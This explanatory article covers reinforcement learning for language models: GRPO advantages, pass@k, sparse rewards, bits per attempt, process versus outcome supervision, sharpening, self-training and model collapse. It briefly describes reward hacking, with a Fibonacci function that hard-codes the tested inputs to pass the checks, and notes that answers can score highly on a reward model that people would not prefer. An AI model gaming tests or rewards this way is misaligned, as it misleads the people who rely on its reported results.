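# Sample Efficiency, Sparse Rewards and Self-Improvement in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

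## How language models learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program tries something, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers developed it on games and robots, where nobody can write down the right move for every situation but the result is easy to judge. Since about 2022, AI companies have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. They first used it to make the models more helpful to talk to, and from late 2024 increasingly to make them better at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools.

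The method works well when a program can check the answer and the model already gets it right some of the time. Four problems remain open outside that case: learning when success is rare, learning from fewer attempts, learning from signals the model produces itself, and explaining what the trained model has learned.

A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large share of the public web. This stage, called pretraining, leaves the model with a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer a question and stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order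 and the deadline for an internet gambling law. Engineers usually follow pretraining with some fine-tuning on written examples of good answers. Both stages train the model to imitate text, so somebody has to supply that text. Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write a good answer, as long as someone or something can recognise one.

### From a score to an update

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) applies the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to text with little change. The language model is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, and the reward usually comes once, at the end. Lambert summarises training as a loop of sampling several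 answers to many questions, shifting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating the process with the same questions.

The shift follows a formula known as the policy gradient:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to token *a* after text *s*. The gradient term is the direction to nudge every parameter to make this token more likely. Ψ measures how good the outcome was. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and a Ψ of zero leaves the parameters unchanged.

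Training doesn't need the gradient of the reward, so it can use a reward such as "the tests passed", which can't be differentiated. The goal is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of p(τ)·R(τ) over all possible rollouts τ, where p(τ) is the probability of a rollout and R(τ) is its reward. Only the probability depends on θ. Because ∇p = p·∇log p, the gradient of the sum equals the average of R(τ)·∇log p(τ) over rollouts that the model itself produces, and this average can be estimated by sampling. The probability of a rollout is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. This gives the formula above, with the reward in place of Ψ.

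Raw rewards make for a noisy estimate. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the score that one would have expected on that prompt. This leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces the noise. Reward minus baseline is the advantage: how much better the attempt did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, estimates the baseline with a second network of about the same size as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got rid of that second network. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of G attempts at the same prompt and scores each attempt against the others:

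Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token in attempt *i* then receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The algorithm keeps PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question and a pool of about 144,000 questions. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on a benchmark of competition mathematics and from 82.9% to 88.2% on school word problems.

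A small case shows what the formula does. Take a question from Lambert: what is the sum of the primes below 20? The answer is 77. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two come out right, so that the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Apart from rounding, the two pushes up and the six pushes down cancel. (These figures divide by eight inside the standard deviation. Software that divides by seven gets +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to the clipping rule, lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

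If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, it would have received +2.65 and the failures −0.38 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts agree. With two successes in eight, each success would then receive +0.75. The drawback, as Lambert points out, is less weight on hard questions where one lucky attempt found the answer, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

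Now suppose that all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero; *OR Else* prevents this by including the usual small constant in the denominator. All eight advantages are then exactly zero, as they would be if all eight attempts succeeded. The model may have written tens of thousands of tokens, but none of them moves it towards a solution. Only the penalty for drift, which is unrelated to the question, can still change the model.

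For this reason, many teams filter their problems before training. They sample perhaps 16 answers to each one and, Lambert reports, keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This is a sensible use of computing time, but it also removes the problems that the model cannot yet solve.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that a model's one attempt at a problem is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

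In practice nobody knows p, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives a biased answer. Their model, OpenAI's Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written Python problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

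Averages like these hide wide variation between problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems and the success rate of a single attempt at each. The other columns below are calculated from that rate, assuming attempts are independent. The last column is the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, as GRPO requires.

| Problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@100 | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
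|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.77 | above 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Undo a cyclic shuffle of letters in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

On the letter-shuffling problem, only about one group in 25 would produce any update. Using groups of 64 would raise that to roughly one in four, but each group would require eight times as many samples.

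A high pass@k is of limited use to a user without a way to pick out the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of problems within 100 attempts when they used unit tests to select the attempt. Selecting the attempt to which the model gave the highest average token probability solved 44.5%, and making a single attempt solved 37.7%. On any account, reinforcement learning does much of its work by closing this gap, so that an answer that used to appear once in many tries appears on the first.

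### Where the score comes from

Many requests have no correct answer to check against. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness matter and readers will judge answers differently. For such requests, the score is based on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's attempts. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model only approximates human preferences, and long training against it can produce answers that it rates highly but people would not.

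Automatic checks avoid the stand-in. For the sum of primes, a short program extracts the final number from the text and compares it with 77. For a function that should return Fibonacci numbers, a program runs the code and tests whether inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, although some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) formulates GRPO for this right-or-wrong case, which includes the worked example.

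The third source of reward is a judge model, a language model that reads the attempt and grades it, sometimes against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a judge model compares new pairs of answers during training, which people would otherwise have to do. A judge can score almost anything that can be described in words, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

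### Four open problems

When success is rare, the problem is that all the attempts in a group often fail. The letter-shuffling function is a mild case, since Codex got it right once in 200 attempts. At a success rate of one in 10,000, more than 99% of groups of 64 attempts would contain no successes. A reward is called sparse if it is almost always zero or comes only at the end of a long attempt.

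Learning from fewer attempts is also hard because the model gets only one reward for a whole attempt. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Suppose the model adds up the primes correctly to a running total of 17, then writes that 17 + 11 is 27, and makes no other mistakes on the way to 76. Six of its seven additions are right, but in the group with two successes, every token of this attempt gets −0.58. Working out which steps caused the failure is called credit assignment. A denser signal would help. *DeepSeekMath* tried one in which a reward model scored each step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from that token to the end of the attempt. But this requires building a scorer that can judge individual steps.

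Without the correct answer, 77, a training program can still have the model answer the question eight times and reward whichever answer is most common. Yu and colleagues list several methods of this kind, along with others that reward the model's own confidence. These rewards are called intrinsic because they come from the model's outputs, with no outside check. Voting works as well as an answer key if five of the eight attempts give 77, but if five give 76, training makes that mistake more frequent and the next vote more lopsided. The problem of self-improvement is how far a model can improve using rewards it generates itself.

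Even when a model's score rises, it is hard to explain what the model has learned. In the Fibonacci example, a function that returns 55 when the input is 10, and otherwise returns the input unchanged, passes all three tests and earns the same reward as a correct program. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reading the code would expose it here, but the change that training made inside the network is much harder to interpret. Even without reward hacking, it can be unclear whether training only made the model's already likely answers more likely (sharpening) or produced a new ability (discovery). Zhang and colleagues list sharpening versus discovery among the field's unsettled questions.

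### What counts as a sample

Papers on all four problems report that a method is "sample efficient", meaning that it gets more improvement from each unit of experience. The unit varies between papers, and whether a method counts as efficient can depend on which unit is used. Yu and colleagues distinguish external data, such as human labels and worked solutions, from experience that the model generates, such as rollouts. A method may use little of one and a lot of the other.

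The most striking case in their survey is a study that trained a model on a single problem and got results comparable to training on 7,500. This cut the number of distinct problems, and of answers that someone had to write down, by a factor of several thousand, but it may not have reduced the number of rollouts. Training of this sort can pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, as Lambert notes, with fresh attempts each time. Majority voting relies even more on rollouts in place of written answers, since it needs no answer key but has to collect several attempts before it can score any of them.

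Filtering out useless groups can also make training look more sample-efficient than it is. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, samples more prompts than it needs and drops every group whose advantages are all zero. Every remaining group contributes to the update, so progress per update looks good, but the model still had to generate the discarded attempts. GRESO, another method in the survey, does save rollouts, because it uses a prompt's history to predict that a group will be uninformative and skips it before the model generates anything. Sorting problems by difficulty before training takes 16 attempts per problem in Lambert's example, and these are easy to leave out of a comparison.

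A claim of sample efficiency means little unless its author specifies the unit. Two rollouts may differ in length by a factor of a hundred, so counting rollouts doesn't show how many tokens the model generated. Some methods update the model only on the minority of tokens where it was most uncertain what to write next. Yu and colleagues report that this maintains or even improves performance, but the model still has to generate all the other tokens. Compute can also be measured in more than one way. In his lecture slides *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts reinforcement learning ahead of pretraining in compute use at the frontier, but cautions that its share is smaller when measured in arithmetic operations than in hours of processor time, because so much of the time goes into sampling.

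### Before language models

Most of these difficulties are older than language models. The best-known test of sparse rewards was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must get down a ladder, across a pole and a platform, past an enemy and up another ladder before scoring any points. DQN, the DeepMind program that had mastered many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Some researchers added an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for reaching screens that the program has seldom seen. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) used a bonus that shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, and its agent got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. The program in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga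 and colleagues, 2020) kept an archive of promising situations, returned to one, and explored from there. It averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for the average human. In the same paper, PPO controlled a simulated robot arm and was rewarded only for placing an object on the right shelf, and it never earned that reward in a billion frames.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, made failed attempts useful for learning by replaying each one with the goal changed to whatever the attempt achieved. For example, a hockey shot that misses to the right would have been a good shot at a net further to the right. On a toy task of flipping bits one at a time to match a target string, the standard algorithm could handle up to 13 bits, and with relabelled goals it could handle 50. They argue that exploration bonuses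 would not have helped the standard algorithm, because there are too many strings to visit. Another way to deal with sparse rewards, used in Go, is self-play. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi only from games against itself, and Zhang and colleagues count it among the systems that surpassed world champions. An opponent of equal strength wins about half the time, so a program that plays itself both wins and loses at every stage of training, even though the reward comes only at the end of each game.

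All of these programs except the original AlphaGo, which had first studied human games, began from random behaviour, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on text. If a program typed tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer would be about 1 in 10^47, and no bonus for novelty would make up for that. Before any reinforcement learning, Codex wrote a correct letter-unshuffling function, much longer than ten tokens, once in 200 tries. Pretraining greatly narrows the search because nearly everything the model samples is at least sensible text. Lambert cites several indications that reinforcement learning for reasoning only became practical with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, which fits the idea that the starting model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes. It is also easier to return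 to a promising point in text. Ecoffet and colleagues needed an archive and a simulator to do this, but a language model only needs to be given the same prompt and tokens again, because they make up the whole state. The benefit of pretraining is limited by the model's success rate, though, and on problems where that rate is close to zero, the arithmetic of the all-failed group applies in full.

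## What theory says about rare rewards and self-training

When every attempt in a group fails, the model has nothing to learn from. The success rate p, the chance that a single attempt is right, is the main factor in how often this happens and how much the model can learn when it doesn't.

### What a yes-or-no reward can teach

The information in a right-or-wrong reward is, on average, its binary entropy:

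H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The average information from each attempt is 1 bit when the success rate p is 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1, about 0.08 at p = 0.01 and about 0.0015 at p = 0.0001. A problem that the model solves 99% of the time gives as little information as one that it fails 99% of the time. Lambert's rule of keeping problems with success rates between 20% and 80% keeps those that give at least 0.72 bits per attempt.

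At p = 0.01, a success carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a failure carries about 0.014 bits. Successes therefore account for about four-fifths of the expected information, even though only one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

GRPO gets even less from failures, because an all-failed group produces no update. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a group of G contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.01 and G = 16, this is about 85%. Increasing the group size to 64 lowers it to 53% but takes four times as many attempts. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 attempts at p = 0.01 and about 30,000 at p = 0.0001.

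Success rates fall this low quickly as tasks get longer. If a solution needs n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, then p = qⁿ. The table uses q = 0.95.

| Steps that must all be right | Success rate p | Bits per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.97 | below 0.01% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.39 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.05 | 91% |
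| 200 | 0.004% | 0.0006 | 99.9% |

By the same formula, raising q from 0.95 to 0.98 lifts the success rate on the 100-step task from 0.6% to 13%, so a model that almost never succeeds may be fairly close to succeeding often. Real steps aren't independent, though. A model that corrects its mistakes will succeed more often than the table shows, and one that has misread the question will fail however reliable its steps are.

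### Bits per attempt and bits per token

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman and others at the AI company of that name, turns this into a general limit on policy-gradient training. The update from one attempt is U = S·A, where A is the advantage and S is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. S depends only on the model and on what it wrote. Given the training so far, it therefore contains no information about the unknown reward function R, and everything the update can teach about R has to come through A. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that no calculation on a signal can add information to it,

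I(U; R | history) ≤ I(A; R | S, history) ≤ H(A)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If A can take B different values, its entropy H(A) is at most log₂ B bits. This limit is the same whether an attempt has ten tokens or 100,000, so it is written as O(1) bits per attempt.

The post tests a consequence of this using LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. In one of the company's runs, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. Those 320,000 attempts could supply at most 320,000 bits, at one bit each, and only about 26,000 bits at a success rate of 1%. The smallest possible add-on for that model has about 3 million parameters, so it should have ample room for this information, and training it worked as well as training the whole network. DeepSeek's R1-Zero,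 an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts in training, which could supply at most 5.3 million bits.

Training on text appears to provide far more information per token. Thinking Machines puts the loss on typical language-model data at around one bit per token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes a rough check using GPT-4, which it takes to have about a trillion parameters, or 3 × 10^13 bits, trained on about 10^13 tokens. That gives 3 bits of capacity per token, but it counts nearly every stored digit of a parameter as usable. The result would be 0.2 bits per token using 2 bits per parameter, a figure Thinking Machines takes from experiments on synthetic data. Even that is hundreds of times more per token than a single bit spread over an attempt of several thousand tokens.

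Reinforcement learning works despite this inefficiency, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why. Part of the answer is that bits from text and bits from rewards aren't equally useful. Many of the bits in a page of text only record word choices, such as "so" rather than "therefore". The loss measures how much information it would take to memorise the text, which Thinking Machines acknowledges is more than a model needs to do better on new text. A reward bit is at least about success. A few reward bits can also change behaviour a great deal if the model can already produce the alternatives, since 20 bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a million.

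The limit is also only an upper bound. A policy that never earns a reward has an advantage with zero entropy and learns nothing, according to the post. The argument may apply only to policy gradients. A method that also trained the model to predict its environment, such as the error message a program will produce, could learn more from the same attempt.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published a month later, describes a way to get a denser signal. The model being trained, the student, writes an attempt, and a stronger model, the teacher, reports how probable it finds each token that the student wrote. The advantage of a token is

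log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

so the student gets a separate score for each of its N tokens, and the information can grow with N. The post shows a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning and left the wrong final answer alone, since that answer followed predictably from what came before.

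These extra bits describe what the teacher would have written, so they are only as good as the teacher's knowledge. The student must also be able to write what the teacher prefers, because this kind of training reweights what the student already produces. If the student lacks the relevant knowledge, for example because it has never seen a company's internal documents, the post recommends ordinary fine-tuning on examples first.

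In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) do without the stronger teacher. Their model makes an attempt, is given the outcome, and writes a few bullet points about what went wrong. The same model then acts as the teacher. With those notes placed before the prompt, it scores the tokens the model writes without them. They describe this as extracting O(T) bits from an attempt of T tokens, instead of O(1).

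The inequality that Thinking Machines used shows a flaw in that count. The notes are produced from the prompt, the attempt, the model and the outcome, and only the outcome provides new information about what the task rewards. If the outcome is just a pass or fail, the thousands of token scores derived from it still contain at most one bit about the task. The count is better justified when the outcome includes an error message or other feedback from the environment, which Liu and colleagues also allow. Reflection can still help in the pass-or-fail case, because the model may know enough to guess which step caused the failure, and the notes let the update use that knowledge. This would improve credit assignment with the same information, and training experiments find gains from dense feedback of this sort.

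### Does the learner need a score for every step?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner that receives a score for each step (process supervision) doesn't need far fewer attempts than one that sees only the result (outcome supervision).

They consider a fixed collection of n past attempts, each with H steps, and a learner that knows only the total reward of each attempt. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, when added up, best fit the observed totals. It then uses these estimated step rewards as if someone had supplied them. When the learner uses them to predict how well a new policy will do, its error is at most of the order of

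H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / n )

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the old attempts cover the new policy: it is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any particular action in any particular situation more often than the old one did. Learning from step rewards depends on C as well, so the two kinds of supervision differ by no more than powers of H.

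This isn't obviously possible, because the learner might overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount and still fit the totals. The proof relies on many attempts passing through the same situation with different beginnings and different endings. An error in rating the beginnings can then cancel against all the endings only if it is nearly the same for every beginning.

Two attempts by a language model can't cross in this way once they differ, because the situation is usually defined as everything written so far. Jia and colleagues concede, when they discuss training on preferences, that C then essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole attempts, which can grow exponentially with length. The theorem is therefore much less reassuring for language models that work token by token than its main claim suggests. "Up to powers of H" is also a loose guarantee.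 For a fixed error, the bound requires a number of attempts proportional to H³, a factor of a million at 100 steps, though a learner may need far fewer.

The paper's second result is more directly useful for text. It shows that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step-by-step reward without changing which policy is best. To estimate the advantage, a program restarts the model from a point partway through an attempt and counts how often it finishes correctly. In the sum of primes from the previous section, suppose the model reaches 77 in six of eight continuations from the running total of 17, but in none of eight once it has written that 17 + 11 is 27. That step then has an advantage of about −0.75, estimated without anyone marking it by hand. This takes 16 more attempts for one step, and if no continuation succeeds from either point, the estimate is zero and doesn't show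 whether the step was good. The same paper shows that using the raw chance of success after each step, without subtracting the chance before it, can lead training to a worse policy.

*When* step labels help is a separate question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes it as previously open and offers a theoretical answer for a narrower problem, learning from a fixed number of labelled examples to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. In its running example, a legal compliance assistant, a case with 12 reasoning steps needs 12 judgements under process supervision and one under outcome supervision. The same number of examples can therefore require very different amounts of labelling, so it matters here too whether a comparison counts examples or judgements.

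### Coverage of good answers

Neither kind of supervision helps if the model never produces a good attempt to score. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this with a quantity called the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y

Here π_base is the base model and π\* is the best policy that training could reach, given a penalty for drifting from the base model. C_cov is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. If the base model gives good answers 1% of the time and the best policy gives only good answers, C_cov is at least 100.

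The paper counts two costs separately: how many answers the algorithm has scored, and how many it draws from the model. The distinction matters because coverage affects them differently. Simple methods, which score whatever they sample, need a number of scores that grows with C_cov. Algorithms that deliberately seek out informative answers can avoid this, at least on paper. But the paper's main lower bound says that no algorithm in its framework can avoid the second cost. The number of draws must be at least of the order of

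min{ C_cov, exp(R_max / β) }

unless the algorithm scores a fixed fraction of all possible answers. R_max is the largest reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The second term appears because a strong penalty limits how far the best policy can be from the base model.

The proof uses a problem in which one good answer is hidden among many. The algorithm may sample from any adjusted version of the model, but an adjustment makes the good answer likely only if its direction is almost exactly right. To find that answer, the algorithm can either search through the directions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters, or draw about C_cov answers from the base model.

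Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that nearly achieves the best of both. It draws many answers from the base model, describes each prompt-answer pair by a list of numerical features, and sends a pair for scoring only if its features differ enough from those of pairs already scored. The number of answers it scores doesn't depend on coverage, but the number it draws does. This saves a lot when scoring requires a laboratory test or an hour of an expert's time, but little when it only requires checking whether a number equals 77.

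Searching within an answer could require far fewer draws. If the best policy gives each token twice the probability that the base model does, the ratio for a 30-token answer is 2^30, about a billion, but the ratio for any one token is only 2. Foster and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can return to partial answers and explore from there, the number of draws it needs depends on the token-level ratio. The proof assumes that the best policy has the same simple token-by-token form as the model, which doesn't generally follow from the reward having a simple form. They present the result as a proof of concept.

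All of these theorems concern a simplified model, equivalent to a network in which training changes only the last layer. The lower bound also uses a single prompt. Real training changes every layer and mixes many problems, so practice on easy problems might raise the success rate on hard ones. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because with one prompt there are no easier problems to learn from.

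### Sharpening

A model that trains on its own judgement doesn't receive even the single bit per attempt that an outside reward provides. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why such training should help, since by the data-processing inequality it can't create information that the model lacks. They propose that a model may contain knowledge that it can't easily express. It can quickly calculate the probability of any given answer, but finding its own most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no fast method is known and most experts doubt that one exists.

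Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and always continues in the same way, so that single answer has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most likely token at each step never finds this answer, because A is the more likely first token.

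Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the answers that score highest on a self-reward, a measure of the model's own certainty. Their theorems use the log-probability of the whole answer under the base model as the self-reward. Let y\*(x) be the most probable answer to prompt x under the base model. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A δ below one half is enough in practice, because choosing the most probable token at each step then produces y\*(x).

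They analyse two ways of doing this. The first draws N answers per prompt, keeps the most probable, and fine-tunes the model on those. The second uses reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a drift penalty of strength β. The ideal result of the second method is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose the model has three possible answers to the primes question, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With β = 1, the formula squares and rescales these to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. With β = 0.1, it raises them to the 11th power, which gives 0.81, 0.19 and less than 0.01 after rescaling. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so with β = 0.1 accuracy rises from 40% to 81% if the first answer is 77, but falls from 35% to 19% if the first is 76 and the second is 77.

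Coverage limits this process as well. The coefficient is now the average of 1 / π_base(y\*(x) | x), and the paper proves that, in the worst case, any method that samples and evaluates answers needs a number of samples proportional to it, up to logarithmic factors. The first method nearly matches that bound. The reinforcement learning method also needs a clear margin between the best answer and the runner-up, because two almost equally likely answers earn almost the same reward. However, a version of it with deliberate exploration can avoid the coverage requirement when the set of possible models has a suitable structure.

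No theorem here establishes that the model's most probable answers are right, so the case for sharpening has to be made task by task. Huang and colleagues treat this assumption as an empirical matter and report evidence for it. They drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks, and choosing the most probable answer often beat taking the most probable token at each step. On competition mathematics, correct answers from one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, had noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones.

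### The gap between producing and checking

A model can also base its self-reward on something other than probability, such as a score out of ten that it gives its answer after rereading it. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how useful such scores are by the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after weighting them by its own scores, minus the accuracy before. If two of eight answers are right and the model discards four wrong ones, accuracy rises from 25% to 50% and the gap is 25 percentage points. If it discards four at random, the expected gap is zero.

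For a single prompt, a line of algebra shows what the gap depends on. Let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be the weight that the model's mark gives it. The weighted accuracy is E[uw] / E[w], so

gap = E[uw] / E[w] − E[u] = Cov(u, w) / E[w]

The gap is positive exactly when right answers tend to get higher marks than wrong ones, and negative when wrong answers do. It is zero when the model gives every answer the same mark. It is also zero when every answer is wrong, because u then doesn't vary, so self-training faces the same obstacle as GRPO on problems that the model never solves.

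Song and colleagues list three requirements for self-improvement: answers that vary in quality, scores that track quality, and an update that faithfully reproduces the answers as weighted by their scores. They call the accuracy gained by this weighting the gap, and the model's accuracy rises in each round by at least the gap minus the error in the update. They measured the gap by drawing 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all released by 2024. On two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest models had no positive gap with almost any scoring method, even though they solved a fair number of problems. For larger models that reasoned in writing before giving a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute. When one model scored another's answers, the gap was wider with a stronger scoring model and narrower with a stronger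 answering model.

Repeating the process shrank the gap to about zero within a handful of rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on model size, and the answers became less varied. This fits the idea that self-training extracts hidden knowledge. Once a model reliably writes answers it would have rated highly, it can no longer use its own ratings to improve them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, try to detect that point from the training data. They fit a small language model to the text from one round of self-training and measure how much harder it finds the text from the next. If the fit is exact, the difference is

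KL(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) + H(Pₜ) − H(Pₜ₋₁)

where Pₜ is the distribution of text in round t. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new text departs from the old. The other two give the change in variety. In a 15-round run with a 4-billion-parameter model that set its own questions and took its majority answers as correct, this measure reached zero at round 3. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and began its decline at round 9. Reward variance and three measures of variety gave no such warning. The measure detects novelty, though, and has no way to recognise truth, so a round full of new mistakes would also score well.

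### When generated text replaces real text

In the work on sharpening and on the gap, the model selects among its answers before it learns from them. If it trains on its output without selecting, theory predicts that the output will slowly lose variety, which is known as model collapse.

Suppose a model that only copies frequencies uses a certain method of proof 1% of the time. It writes 100 proofs, and a new model learns to match exactly those 100, with no other data. The chance that the method is missing from the sample is 0.99^100, or 37%, and if it is missing, no later model will ever use it. On average the method's share doesn't change from one round to the next, so no single round looks biased. But a method that disappears can't return, while one that gains share can still lose it later. The probability that two random proofs use different methods shrinks on average by a factor of 1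 − 1/n per round, where n is the sample size, so after 100 rounds of 100 proofs it falls to about 37% of its starting value. Larger samples slow this decline. Adding fresh real data in every round changes the outcome, because a lost method can then return.

These figures shouldn't be applied to real models, because a neural network generalises instead of copying frequencies, but the direction of the effect seems to carry over. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own unselected answers, which on average should have changed nothing. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests this happened because every finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, and the differences accumulate.

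Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) summarise the main research on collapse in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described how models degenerate over successive generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even a very small share of generated text can be enough to stop a larger training set from helping. The second harm is different because a model can stop benefiting from more data without losing its rare methods, so a steady supply of real text may prevent one problem but not the other.

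### What an outside signal adds

A perfect checker makes the weight w equal to u, so for any p above zero the gap reaches its maximum of 1 − p. Selection no longer depends on whether the model's confident answers are right. In the example with three answers, a checker selects 77 even if the model rates 76 higher. Each attempt also provides up to H(p) bits of information about the task that weren't in the model before.

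When a model has no chance of producing a correct answer (p = 0), a checker adds nothing, however accurate it is. The model then needs help that lets it produce good answers, such as a worked solution, a hint or a teacher's text. Thinking Machines similarly uses fine-tuning on a teacher's examples to give a student model new possible answers, and on-policy distillation to choose among them.

A model can get better at some tasks without outside information. The rules of Go fit on a page and in principle determine perfect play, but AlphaZero needed millions of games to turn them into strong play. The data-processing inequality limits the information a system can have, but not how much useful computation it can do with that information. Huang and colleagues make the same point when they call self-improvement a computational phenomenon. However, AlphaZero could use the rules to determine without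 error who had won each game, while a language model that marks its own essays has no equally reliable check.

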